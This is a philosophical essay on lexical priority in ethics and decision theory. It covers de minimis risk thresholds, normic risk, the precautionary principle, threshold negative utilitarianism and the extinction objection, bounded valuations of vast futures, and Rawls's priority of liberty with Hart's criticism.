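A risk small enough to leave out of a decision is called de minimis. Here, the doctor sets a threshold, say 1 in 50 million, and ignores every outcome less likely than that. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and compares the options as before. The fatal reaction is now excluded, so giving the drug has a score of (0, 0), which is better than the score for leaving the headache untreated.

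Critics complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Lee-Stronach answers that the threshold can vary with the situation, and that the right one is the one that would produce the best expected results if people followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of their information and the time they have. This justification depends on human limits, but Smith thinks that even an ideal reasoner could have grounds to ignore tiny risks, because treating every decision as a matter of life and death hides the value of everything else.

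In Lee-Stronach's main example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. A higher limit would please passengers and make careless pedestrians very rare, but more people would die if pedestrians were careless anyway.

| | Chance of carelessness | Safety score if careless | Expected safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.001 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Keep the limit | 0.45 | −2 | −0.9 |

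Without a threshold, ranked components require the official to keep the limit. Lee-Stronach's threshold drops any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely one, which here means odds below 1 to 99. Carelessness under the higher limit has odds of 1 to 999, so it drops out and the official should raise the limit. But if the safety scores count deaths, the official has chosen the option with more expected deaths, even though the theory lets passengers' pleasure only break ties. A threshold on probability ignores how bad the discarded outcome is. Lee-Stronach could reply that the threshold should be lower when the stakes are higher, but the official then has to consider the size of a possible disaster before deciding whether to ignore it.

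Small risks also add up. If the doctor treats three headache patients, the chance that at least one dies is about 3 in 100 million, which is above her threshold. She may treat each patient considered separately, but if she considers treating all three together, she has to take the risk of death into account, and lexical priority forbids the treatment. If the threshold is set at odds of 1 to 99, the same reversal happens at about a million patients. With a billion patients, about ten will die, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000.

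Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, describe a dilemma about whether to apply such a threshold locally or globally. If the doctor applies it to one prescription at a time, she can ignore risks that together make a death practically certain. If she applies it to everything she does, she needs to remember every past risk and foresee every future one. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) conclude that a theory of how people should decide should not include a de minimis threshold.

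### How finely to describe the outcomes

Even for a single act, whether a risk exceeds the threshold can depend on how outcomes are counted. In a version of one of Smith's examples, a doctor hands over a pill taken at random from a pile of 100 million, ten of which are poisoned and the rest of which cure headaches. The chance of handing over a poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, which is above the threshold of 1 in 50 million. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 100 million, so all ten fall below the threshold and are ignored.

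Grouping equally bad outcomes doesn't solve the problem. If the ten pills would each kill one person, they form a single outcome and the doctor may not hand one over. If the first would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten, they form ten different outcomes and the doctor may ignore them all. Listing every pill separately is worse, because every outcome then falls below the threshold and none is left to include in the calculation.

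Lee-Stronach's odds-based threshold prevents this collapse, since the most likely outcome is never ignored. But whether the doctor may proceed still depends on how the outcomes are described. If "a harmless pill" is a single outcome, poisoning is far less likely and is ignored, so the doctor may proceed. If each of the 100 million pills is a separate outcome, all are equally likely, so none is ignored and the doctor may not proceed.

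Lee-Stronach replies that a moral theory must specify which descriptions matter. An official worried about fairness might look at the risk to particular groups, such as children at weekends, while one worried about a nuclear accident might care only about the total risk. The reply is reasonable, but two people who agree on the priority and on every probability can then still reach opposite verdicts.

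Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a different kind of cut-off, called Filtered Maximization. It assigns outcomes a "duty value", rejects acts whose expected duty value is too low, and picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. If a death has a duty value of −1 and the limit is −0.000001, the filter rejects the first two drugs but allows the doctor to use the third for headaches. Splitting an outcome doesn't change an expected value, so the pile of pills is not a problem. Accumulation still is, because treating 101 patients, counted as a single act, would fall below the limit.

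### Measuring risk by abnormality

Smith traces the instability to using probability both to decide which outcomes to consider and to decide how much weight to give them. He still uses probability to weight outcomes, but he decides which ones to consider by what he calls normic risk. The normic risk of an outcome depends on how much explanation it would need, given the evidence. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown. If a poker opponent is dealt a better hand than yours, that may be unlikely, but it needs no special explanation.

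The most normal outcomes have an abnormality of 0, and higher numbers mean that more explanation is needed. The doctor may ignore outcomes above some chosen level. The central rule is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y),

because explaining either one is enough to explain why "X or Y" is true. It follows that nobody can make a serious risk disappear by dividing it up. If an outcome is normal enough to need considering, at least one of its parts is too. Finer descriptions can still change a verdict, but Smith proves that there is always a point after which further division makes no difference.

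A short drive to the pharmacy and a random draw from a pile of pills containing one poisoned pill can carry the same one-in-100-million chance of killing someone, yet differ in normic risk. A fatal crash would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, so the driver may ignore it. Drawing the poisoned pill needs no more explanation than drawing any other. Since some pill has to be drawn, every draw has an abnormality of 0, and nobody may ignore the poison however large the pile is. This matches the common feeling that driving to fetch painkillers is fine but entering a friend in a death lottery to get them is not. It also offers a reply to the argument that anyone who crosses a road to pick up a dropped banknote has already accepted a small chance of death for a small gain, because Smith holds that crossing a road is not that kind of gamble.

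The doctor's drug is a harder case, because its one-in-100-million risk doesn't settle whether a fatal reaction would be abnormal. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* discusses building materials that might release radon, a radioactive gas. Knowing that levels are low on average doesn't make a high level abnormal, but a thorough test that found no radioactivity might. By the same reasoning, if the doctor knows only that the drug kills one patient in 100 million, she can't ignore the fatal reaction, so under lexical priority she must not use the drug for headaches. She can perhaps ignore the reaction if she has tested the patient for all its known causes. Much of the evidence about rare side effects is statistical, so the normic approach may justify ignoring a risk of death less often in medicine than in driving.

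A rule that lets people ignore abnormal outcomes can also let them ignore very likely ones. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith imagines a damaged roof resting on 20 supports, all of which must hold. Builders have tested each one, so any particular failure would be abnormal. If each support has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that the roof collapses is 64%. But the collapse is no more normal than the most normal of the 20 failures, so the rule lets someone thinking of moving in ignore it. Smith admits that a stricter threshold for this one case would look ad hoc, and leaves the problem open. Ignoring only outcomes that are both abnormal and improbable doesn't help, because the collapse can be described as many separate outcomes, each of them improbable.

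Smith's account permits people to ignore abnormal outcomes but doesn't require it. They may also choose by ordinary expected value, so a cautious tenant can refuse to move in. The drawback of this flexibility is that the account often permits either of two opposite choices without providing a way to decide between them.

Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that if two drugs are identical except that one would kill in some highly abnormal situation, ignoring that situation makes them equally good. In reply, Smith suggests using full expected value to break the tie. This gives the right answer in this case, but if the deadlier drug tastes slightly better, there is no tie to break and a doctor may choose it.

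### A ceiling on headaches

The final repair keeps ordinary expected value, with a single number for each outcome, and limits how bad headaches can be in total. Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach discussed this approach in 2019, as did D. Black in 2020. On the scale described earlier, each headache counts half as much as the one before, so their total approaches −2, the score for a death. With those figures, the doctor could accept almost a 50% chance of killing someone to cure a single headache.

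A lower score for death gives more sensible results. Let death have a badness of D, the first headache a badness of h, and all possible headaches together a badness that never reaches C. A probability p of death is then worth accepting

- to cure one headache, if p × D < h
- to cure some large enough number of headaches, if p × D < C.

With h = 1, C = 2 and D = 2,000,000, the doctor may accept a risk below 1 in 2 million to cure one headache. She may never accept a risk of 1 in a million or more, however many headaches she could cure. The third drug's risk has an expected disvalue of 0.02, so she should use it on a headache. The second drug's risk has an expected disvalue of 20,000, which is far above the ceiling of 2. A ceiling therefore produces something like a de minimis threshold without requiring anyone to ignore small risks.

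Smith's objection still applies, since the tenth sufferer's headache counts for far less than the first sufferer's. Lee-Stronach shows that this also affects choices made over time. In one case, a donor can give $1,000 to a charity that cures headaches or to one whose malaria nets have a 1% chance of saving a life. Saving a life is worth 10, so the nets are worth 0.1, while the headache cures are worth about 5. The donor gives to the headache charity and then unexpectedly receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures are included in the count, a second round is worth only 0.001 and the money should go to the nets. If the count starts again, the donor should fund headache cures again.

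Neither policy works as a general rule. If the count restarts with every donation, paying in monthly instalments does more good than paying the same sum at once. If it never restarts, the value of curing your headache depends on how many headaches people have cured throughout history. Lee-Stronach's solution draws on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's principle that trivial claims don't add up when they compete with a vastly more serious one. The ceiling applies only while someone's life is at stake, so there is none when headaches compete only with hangnails. The count continues for as long as the same person goes without help.

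This explains the unequal treatment better than the claim that the tenth headache matters less in itself. But it makes the value of a cure depend on what else the donor could do, which suits a theory of fair treatment more than a ranking of futures. Barrington argues that, given modest assumptions, no view can both rank some quantity of one good above any quantity of another and ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. If so, replacing lexical priority with a ceiling on value won't remove this dependence.

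### Lexical utilities as a rule of precaution

Environmental law gives lexical priority a practical use. The precautionary principle, in the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics say that no coherent decision rule can express the principle. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines a reply from Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel, who score each outcome twice:

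u₁ = −1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if there isn't; u₂ = all ordinary costs and benefits.

The option with the higher expected u₁ is better, and expected u₂ breaks ties. Expected u₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, so the rule is to minimise that probability and then do as well as possible otherwise. If extinction is the only catastrophe, this closely resembles Bostrom's maxipok rule.

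Defenders of a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe argue that, when nobody can estimate the probabilities and costs precisely, such a simple rule may give better results than a detailed calculation based on guesses. They don't rely on the claim that catastrophe really has absolute priority. Stefánsson agrees that the rule may often give better results in practice, but argues that it must lead to one of three bad results.

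The first is that trivial differences can have enormous consequences. Suppose that a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe and 999 as just bad. Every trusted expert predicts at most 999 without a lockdown, and the economic gain from staying open seems to outweigh the additional illness. Then an unreliable expert predicts 1,000. Because there is some chance that he is right, no economic gain can now justify staying open.

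A vague boundary between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes leaves the government with circular choices or unable to act. If one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, each policy in a long series can be better than the one before, because it adds one patient and enough money to compensate. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic and so worse than the first, which makes the government's choices circular. The government could avoid this by saying that neither option is permissible in borderline cases, but then it can't act at all.

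Extinction is more clearly defined than hospital crowding, but its probability raises the same problem. Before the particle physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN was almost certainly right to dismiss the danger, but it could hardly be 100% sure. If cancelling the experiment would have removed the risk, the lexical rule required cancelling it, whatever its scientific benefits. With a de minimis threshold, CERN could have gone ahead, but dissent from one more professor might have raised the estimated risk just above the threshold. Stefánsson adds that Lee-Stronach's odds and Smith's levels of abnormality are precise enough to have the same problem.

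### Vast numbers and long periods

In a civilisation of a hundred billion people who each get one mild headache a day, the third drug would cure every headache and kill about 1,000 people daily. The table shows whether each rule allows the drug, first for one patient and then as a policy for everyone. The ceiling uses the figures above. In the last row, a death counts as much as 2 million headaches, with no ceiling or priority.

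| | One patient | A hundred billion patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked components | no | no |
| Probability threshold | yes | no |
| Abnormality threshold, if the reaction is abnormal | yes | yes |
| Ceiling on headaches | yes | no |
| Finite weight | yes | yes |

With ranked components, the verdict is the same at any scale, but only because even the first prescription is ruled out. With the probability threshold, the verdict changes once there are three patients. With the ceiling, it changes later, but by 100 patients at the latest. Each patient adds 0.02 to the expected harm while the total benefit stays below 2, so treating 100 people is worse than treating none.

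The abnormality threshold is consistent in a more worrying way. If each death is abnormal enough to ignore, Smith's rule also allows us to ignore the possibility of at least one death today, even though about 1,000 people will die. It treats a day without deaths as normal, when such a day would be astonishing. The roof with a hundred billion supports raises the same problem.

If it is right to accept a tiny risk of death to cure one headache, and a policy is right whenever each act in it is right, then it is right to let about 1,000 people die to cure a hundred billion headaches. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either refuse the risk for one headache or judge the policy differently from the acts in it. A defender of lexical priority might say that each patient takes the risk for her own benefit, so nobody sacrifices one person's life for another's comfort. That could justify prescribing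 the drug, but anyone ranking futures would still have to decide whether the future with the headaches is better than the one with the deaths.

Longer time spans have the same effect as larger numbers. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 10 million adds up to a 9.5% chance of extinction over a million years. With a threshold of 1 in a million, a civilisation that looks one year ahead can always ignore the danger, while one that looks a million years ahead has to put it before everything else. Lee-Stronach's test for choosing a threshold favours the longer view, because always ignoring such risks would reduce the civilisation's chance of surviving by nearly a tenth. But the longer the civilisation hopes to last, the lower its threshold has to be, and the closer it comes to letting every small risk override everything else.

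## Can extreme suffering veto an otherwise excellent future?

Many people who would trade away a little freedom or fairness still balk at torture. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism generalizes this reaction, holding that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) states the view in terms of whole lives. On this version, some level of lifetime welfare is so terrible that adding even one life at that level makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are.

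The threshold view is less closely related to classical negative utilitarianism than its name suggests. On the classical view, usually associated with Karl Popper, we should minimise total suffering, so a world of blissful people who each get one headache is worse than an empty world. Happiness can make up for headaches, broken legs and even some bad lives on the threshold view. This view is also only a claim about which populations are better, so someone can accept it and still think killing is wrong whatever suffering it prevents.

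Some versions apply the threshold to experiences instead of lifetimes. A woman who has one hour of agony and eighty good years doesn't have a tortured life, but on these versions nothing can make up for the hour, not even her own later happiness. These versions are much more demanding, because agonising illnesses and injuries are already common.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen doesn't endorse the threshold view, but shows that it follows from five premises that many people would accept:

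1. Completeness: any two populations are comparable.
2. Transitivity: "at least as good as" is transitive.
3. Separability: people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better.
4. The agony premise: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of mildly bad lives, meaning lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
5. The outweighing premise: for any group of good lives, however large and however blissful, adding it makes things worse if enough mildly bad lives come with it.

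The agony premise contradicts the claim that a vast number of mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. The philosopher Tim Mulgan called this claim the reverse repugnant conclusion.

The proof begins by strengthening the agony premise until it applies to a single person, in the same way as Nebel's argument about excellent and mediocre lives. Suppose the number in the agony premise is ten billion. If one tortured life were not worse than a million mildly bad ones, the first three premises would imply that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as 10¹⁶ mildly bad ones, which contradicts the agony premise. The same contradiction follows for any number in place of a million, so one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.

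Now suppose a trillion blissful lives are also added to the world. By the outweighing premise, adding enough mildly bad lives, perhaps a quadrillion, would make the combination worse than adding nobody. One tortured life is worse than that quadrillion, so a trillion blissful lives plus one tortured life is worse still. The same holds for any number of blissful lives, because more bliss only raises the number of mildly bad lives needed to outweigh it, and one tortured life is worse than any such number.

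*The Weight of Suffering* (Mogensen 2024), the version published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, has the same two key premises and the same conclusion as the working paper.

### Which premise to give up

Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and finds separability nearly as hard to reject. Without separability, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

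Giving up completeness is more plausible but achieves little. Only the first stage of the proof uses it, so the other four premises still imply that some number of tortured lives cannot be compensated for. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. If the threshold is ten billion tortured lives, the expected number stays below it only if each person's risk of such a life is below 1 in 10¹⁸. The four premises also imply that adding good lives along with even one tortured life is never at least as good as adding nobody.

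Someone who rejects the agony premise will probably accept the reverse repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarians already do, and the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson don't see what is repugnant about it. One can reject both the premise and the conclusion by treating large groups of tortured lives as incomparable with large groups of mildly bad ones. But then, if the outweighing premise is true, ending all sentient life at once wouldn't be worse than a future in which enough people have tortured lives, however happy most people in that future would be.

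The agony premise is a lexical claim about two kinds of bad life. Anyone persuaded by the small-steps arguments that enough headaches are worse than torture already has a reason to reject this premise, so the proof gives them no reason to accept its conclusion. The proof is a problem for people who want to give some bads lexical priority over others without giving suffering lexical priority over happiness.

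These people can reject the outweighing premise by using the standard lexical ranking described earlier, which gives each life an important and a trivial number and uses the trivial total only to break ties. Suppose that an excellent life is (1, 0), a mildly bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−5, 0). One excellent life and a billion mildly bad ones total (1, −1,000,000,000), and six excellent lives and one tortured one total (1, 0). Both outcomes are better than no lives at all. A tortured life is still worse than any number of mildly bad lives, but enough excellent lives can make up for it.

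The drawback is that a single excellent life justifies creating any number of people who would be slightly better off never existing. Mogensen suggests that this may matter for judging the world today. A cod can produce a million fry, nearly all of which die very young, and their brief lives may be slightly worse than never existing. If the outweighing premise is true, the lives of such animals could easily outweigh everything good in human life. Southan notes in *Summary* that it might then be better if all sentient existence ceased. But if the premise is false, the best human lives could outweigh the suffering of any number of cod.

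### The child in Omelas

Some philosophers think stories can support the threshold view more directly. In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the happiness of a city depends on keeping one child locked up in filth and misery. Most citizens accept this when they learn of it, but a few leave for good. Many readers sympathise with those who leave, apparently because they think no amount of happiness in the city could make up for the child's suffering.

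Mogensen reads the story differently. Walking away does nothing for the child, so it makes little sense as an attempt to bring about a better outcome and more sense as a refusal to be complicit in what the city is doing to her. He then changes the case so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy it. He no longer feels that the citizens have to rescue her. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing an earlier story of the same kind, reports that his reaction persists even when nobody is using the victim as a means.

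The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is far milder than the worst suffering possible, so the threshold could lie well beyond it. Rescuing her in the revised case also means wrecking a city, which someone might oppose for reasons unrelated to whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. A cleaner test would be whether to create the city and the child together, starting from an empty world.

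These objections weaken the revised case as evidence against a threshold, but they don't restore the original story as evidence for one, because if the child's suffering is nowhere near the threshold, readers who side with her must be reacting to something other than its being crossed.

### Whether utilitarians can accept a threshold

Utilitarianism, as usually defined, doesn't require that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* gives the usual definition as four claims: we ought to promote overall value, only wellbeing has value, everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. None of these requires that a single number represent a life's value. If each life has one entry for extreme suffering and another for everything else, we can still sum each entry impartially across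 lives and give the total for extreme suffering priority. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes continuity, which such a ranking violates.

A critic might reply that "sum" ordinarily means a sum of single numbers, and that the word "utilitarian" is useful because it picks out people who think any loss can be made up for. This objection is mostly about labels. The logical point removes an argument against the threshold, but it gives no reason to believe there is one.

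One argument for a veto rests on a thought experiment in which you live through every life in a possible world, one after another. You understand perfectly how each experience would feel, and you care only about how good or bad your experiences are. A utilitarian should then think that what is best for you is best for the world. If you would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture no matter how much bliss followed, it seems that some suffering cannot be compensated for.

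The setup favors the opposing side because the person who suffers also gets the bliss, whereas in real populations one person suffers and others are happy. Vinding (2020) argues in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering* that it isn't obvious in what sense happiness outweighs suffering, or what justifies saying that it does.

But refusing the offer is weak evidence for a strict threshold. Most people who turn down ten billion years of bliss would turn down 10¹⁰⁰ years with equal confidence, which suggests that they aren't responding to the difference. Their refusal fits the view that no amount of bliss is enough, but it fits equally well the view that some finite amount, too large to imagine, would be enough. The answer may also depend on how long the torture lasts. Many people who would refuse seventy years of it might accept seventy seconds, in which case a defender of the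 threshold has to specify a duration as well as an intensity.

A defender of the veto can hold that any chance of such suffering, however small, takes priority over ordinary happiness. Suppose it were worth accepting a one-in-ten-billion chance of a tortured life to create one blissful life. Making the same trade ten billion times would then seem worthwhile too, and on average it would produce one tortured life alongside ten billion blissful ones. Anyone who rejects the large trade should therefore reject the small one. But every birth carries some risk of a terrible life, and most people think it can still be good to have a child, which gives them a reason to accept the large trade.

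### Where to draw the line

If the threshold is set at the level of a broken hip, the view is almost the same as minimising all suffering, but if it is set at the worst torture imaginable, the view permits a great deal of dreadful suffering. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* compares one person whose suffering just reaches the threshold with a billion people whose suffering falls barely short of it. On this view, the billion people's suffering is the lesser evil, and would be however many more people suffered this way. Someone who threatened to push one victim over the threshold could therefore get a believer to inflict almost equal suffering on any number of others.

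A defender can't avoid this by saying that the threshold applies only to trades between suffering and happiness. If enough happiness can make up for the suffering of a billion people just short of the threshold, but not for the suffering of one person at it, then the billion people's suffering together with that happiness is better than the one person's suffering together with the same happiness. If separability holds, removing the happiness from both sides doesn't change the ranking, so the billion people's suffering is less bad than the one person's.

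One way to make the threshold look less arbitrary is to let the price of suffering climb steeply as it gets closer. If suffering has an intensity s between 0 and 1, with the threshold at 1, the happiness needed to make up for it could be

s ÷ (1 − s).

The amount of good needed to outweigh suffering is 1 at an intensity of 0.5, 99 at 0.99 and 999,999 at 0.999999, and no finite amount is enough at 1. The amount rises without limit as the intensity approaches 1, instead of jumping from a modest figure to infinity. But this doesn't explain why the cutoff should fall at one intensity and not at a slightly higher one. It also implies that a billion people suffering at 0.999999 is a better outcome than one person suffering at 1.

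In a reply printed beneath the same essay, a defender denies that suffering just short of the threshold feels nearly the same as suffering at it. Pain could ease in an endless series of steps without ever leaving the extreme range, just as subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on from 1 never gets as low as 0.2. This is possible in principle, but pain in a body depends on things like skin temperature and how many nerve cells are firing, and a finite number of small reductions can bring these down to nothing. At least one small reduction would then have to make an enormous difference to how the pain feels or to how much it matters.

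The most natural place to draw a line is the point where suffering becomes unbearable, when the sufferer would give anything to make it stop. That point varies with tiredness, fear and how long the pain has lasted, so two people with the same injury could fall on opposite sides of the line. Someone who reaches that point may also decide a year later that life was worth the ordeal.

Another option is to let milder suffering add up until the total reaches the threshold. A billion people in near-extreme pain would then be worse than one person in extreme pain. But *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* points out that, when the total is just short of the threshold, preventing someone from stepping on a toy brick would matter more than bringing great joy to millions. Whether the total is near the threshold could also depend on how many people broke a leg 10,000 years ago or in another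 galaxy, which violates separability.

### Would extinction be better?

Mogensen is most troubled by the objection that the threshold view seems to favour extinction. On this view, if at least one future person is sure to have a tortured life, it would be better if no more people were born, even if all the others would live in bliss. Ordinary utilitarians also prefer extinction to some futures, but only those in which suffering outweighs happiness overall.

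Mogensen offers two partial answers. The threshold could be so extreme that nobody knows whether any life will ever cross it. The view also concerns only the value of populations, so people may have other reasons to keep humanity going, such as the meaning that future generations give to present lives.

The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that the view compares tortured lives only with good lives, and not with murder, violated rights or frustrated desires. Someone who ranks these among the gravest evils could think that a violent extinction would be worse than survival. There are also practical considerations, since humanity might eventually abolish severe suffering, reduce the suffering of wild animals, or behave better than whatever civilisation arose in its place. Even if all sentient life died out, it could evolve again, with hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering along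 the way.

These are good reasons for believers in the threshold not to seek extinction. But if everyone freely chose not to have children, violating nobody's rights, and no other sentient life remained or ever returned, the view would still rank that outcome above a flourishing civilisation of trillions with one tortured member, unless some other grave evil counted against it. The Center questions whether such voluntary extinction would be bad at all, and suggests that evolution may have biased us towards continued existence almost no matter what. Such a bias could explain why people dislike the thought of an empty world, but not why one tortured life should outweigh trillions of flourishing ones.

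### What happens as the future grows

The following calculation is new. Suppose that each life has an independent one-in-10¹² chance of crossing the threshold, which would be an extraordinary achievement by present standards. In a future of N lives,

chance that no life crosses the threshold = (1 − 10⁻¹²)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/10¹²).

For comparison, the last column of the table gives one tortured life a large but finite weight, equal to that of 10¹¹ good lives.

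| Lives in the future | Expected tortured lives | Chance of none | Expected loss with a finite weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10¹² | 1 | 37% | 10% |
| 10¹³ | 10 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | practically zero | 10% |

If extreme suffering has a finite weight, the loss depends on how common tortured lives are, not on how large the future is. A strict veto rejects any future that contains such a life, so a civilisation that keeps the rate of tortured lives constant and very low will still almost certainly fail if it grows large enough. A future of 10²⁸ lives would have at least a 50% chance of passing only if the risk to each life were below about 7 in 10²⁹.

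It matters a great deal whether cases of extreme suffering are independent of each other. A civilisation might protect everyone at once by making such suffering impossible, for instance by changing the biology of pain. If there is a 20% chance of this, at least 20% of futures avoid the veto, however large they are. Under a strict veto, the chance that a vast future is good therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of abolishing extreme suffering completely, since making it very rare hardly helps.

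A rule that ranks futures by how many tortured lives they contain gives better guidance than a strict veto. In a future of 10¹⁵ lives, cutting each life's risk of torture from one in 10¹² to one in 10¹³ spares about 900 people a life of torture. This is a huge improvement under the ranking but makes almost no difference under the veto, because the chance that the future contains no tortured lives rises only from practically zero to about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism supports the ranking, since on that view each additional tortured life makes things worse, whatever good lives accompany it.

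The ranking still places extinction above nearly every vast future, because an empty future contains no tortured lives. The reply that killing is also a grave evil gets weaker as the future gets larger. Suppose that killing someone is a thousandth as bad as creating a tortured life. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive today would then be as bad as creating eight million tortured lives. That is worse than the 1,000 tortured lives expected in a future of 10¹⁵ lives, but far less bad than the 10¹⁶ expected in a future of 10²⁸ lives.

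Ranking futures by the share of people who are tortured would stop size from counting against a future. But adding happy people would then improve any future that contained torture, because it would lower that share. The threshold view is meant to rule out making up for torture by adding happy people.

### Scoring goods and bads separately

A view without lexical priority can be almost as intolerant of suffering as one with it. For the bounded views that Forethought considers, it makes a surprisingly large difference whether the limit applies to goods and bads separately or to the balance between them.

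To see why, measure goods and bads in star systems, and let f(x) = x ÷ (x + 1), which starts at 0 and levels off towards 1. One star system of flourishing people, such as the common-sense utopia, is worth 0.5 and so just counts as mostly great. If g is the amount of good and b the amount of bad, then

separate scoring: V = f(g) − f(b)

joint scoring: V = f(g − b), when g is at least as large as b.

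The function is an illustration, but the case is Forethought's, a civilisation that has spread to all 10²² stars within reach.

| Share of resources that goes to bads | Star systems of bads | Scored separately | Scored jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10²³ | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10²² | 1 | just under 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10²¹ | 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10 | 10²¹ | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If goods and bads are scored separately, the future stops being mostly great once one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bads. The goods are already so close to their limit that the other stars add almost nothing, while the first star system devoted to bads removes half of all the value available.

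This is still much more lenient than a strict veto. One part in 10²² amounts to a whole star system of miserable people, perhaps a hundred billion at a time. If one person's misery counts as much as one person's flourishing, a single miserable life reduces the total by only about one part in 10¹¹. As long as goods exceed bads, the future remains better than extinction, even if it is far from mostly great.

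Joint scoring is much more tolerant of bads, since a future that devotes a tenth of its resources to them can still be close to the best possible. But it can favour extinction when outcomes are uncertain. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000. Extinction would then be the better prospect whenever the chance of the worst future exceeded 1 in 10,001, even if the best feasible future were otherwise guaranteed.

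Separate scoring becomes stricter if goods have a limit but bads do not. Forethought finds it plausible that bads have no limit, because doubling the size of a terrible future would always make it worse. With V = f(g) − b, no quantity of good can make up for more than one star system of bads. This resembles a lexical threshold, but it depends on the total amount of suffering instead of its depth, and it satisfies continuity. A one-in-a-million chance of two star systems of bads lowers expected value by only two millionths of the maximum, so a large enough gain in happiness can justify the risk when goods are still well short of their limit. Once goods are close to the limit, adding more contributes almost no value, and preventing one more minor pain can matter more than any amount of additional joy.

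## Can basic liberties rule out routes to a good future?

A veto on extreme suffering rules out futures because of what they contain. Many people also care how a future comes about. They would oppose a coup that put a wise and kind dictator in charge, even if they expected the country to be happier afterwards. Rawls's priority of liberty is the best-known philosophical support for this attitude, although he meant it for a society's lasting institutions and not for emergencies.

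### Rawls's two principles

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) sets out two principles of justice. The first is that everyone has an equal right to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, compatible with the same set for everyone else. The second is that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to hold, and only if they benefit the least advantaged most. The first principle has lexical priority over the second.

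Rawls's priority of liberty covers only a short list of basic liberties: freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties such as voting, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. The list includes a right to hold personal property, but not a right to own factories or leave an inheritance. Rawls kept the list short because a longer one would weaken the protection of the most essential liberties and bring back the balancing he wanted to avoid.

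A government may not take the vote from a group because its members keep blocking policies that the economy needs, even if those members would themselves gain from the resulting growth. But basic liberties conflict with one another, so a government may limit one to protect another, as when a judge delays press coverage to keep a trial fair. It may also regulate a liberty without restricting it. For example, rules of debate set the order of speakers without limiting what anyone may argue.

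The priority applies only in reasonably favourable conditions, where a society's culture, institutions and economy would let people exercise these liberties if the political will existed. The society doesn't have to be especially rich. The priority therefore doesn't rule out every route that restricts basic liberties. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls allowed a society without these favourable conditions to restrict basic liberties, but only as far as necessary to reach conditions in which everyone could enjoy them.

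In his original argument, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own religion, talents or social position. Someone who might turn out to belong to a religious minority wouldn't risk her freedom of conscience for a higher income. Rawls added that as a society gets richer, extra wealth meets less urgent wants, while people's interest in liberty grows. Beyond some point, he argued, it would be irrational to accept less liberty for more wealth.

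### Hart's criticism and Rawls's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked this argument in "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority" (1973). Some people rarely use their political rights and might reasonably give them up for a while if an authoritarian government would make them much more prosperous. The priority rule would make these people worse off but protect others, so people who don't know which group they belong to can't decide by self-interest whether to adopt it. Hart suspected that Rawls was relying on an unstated ideal of a public-spirited citizen who counts political activity among the chief goods of life.

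Hart's other main complaint was that Rawls gave no way to settle conflicts between liberties. The 1971 principle, which Pomona College's *Rawls on Liberty* (2015) reproduces, entitled everyone to "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties". But a rule against interrupting speakers removes the liberty to interrupt and protects the liberty to speak, and measuring the extent of each doesn't show which matters more. Hart also pointed out that laws against libel or pollution limit liberty in order to prevent harm, not to protect other liberties.

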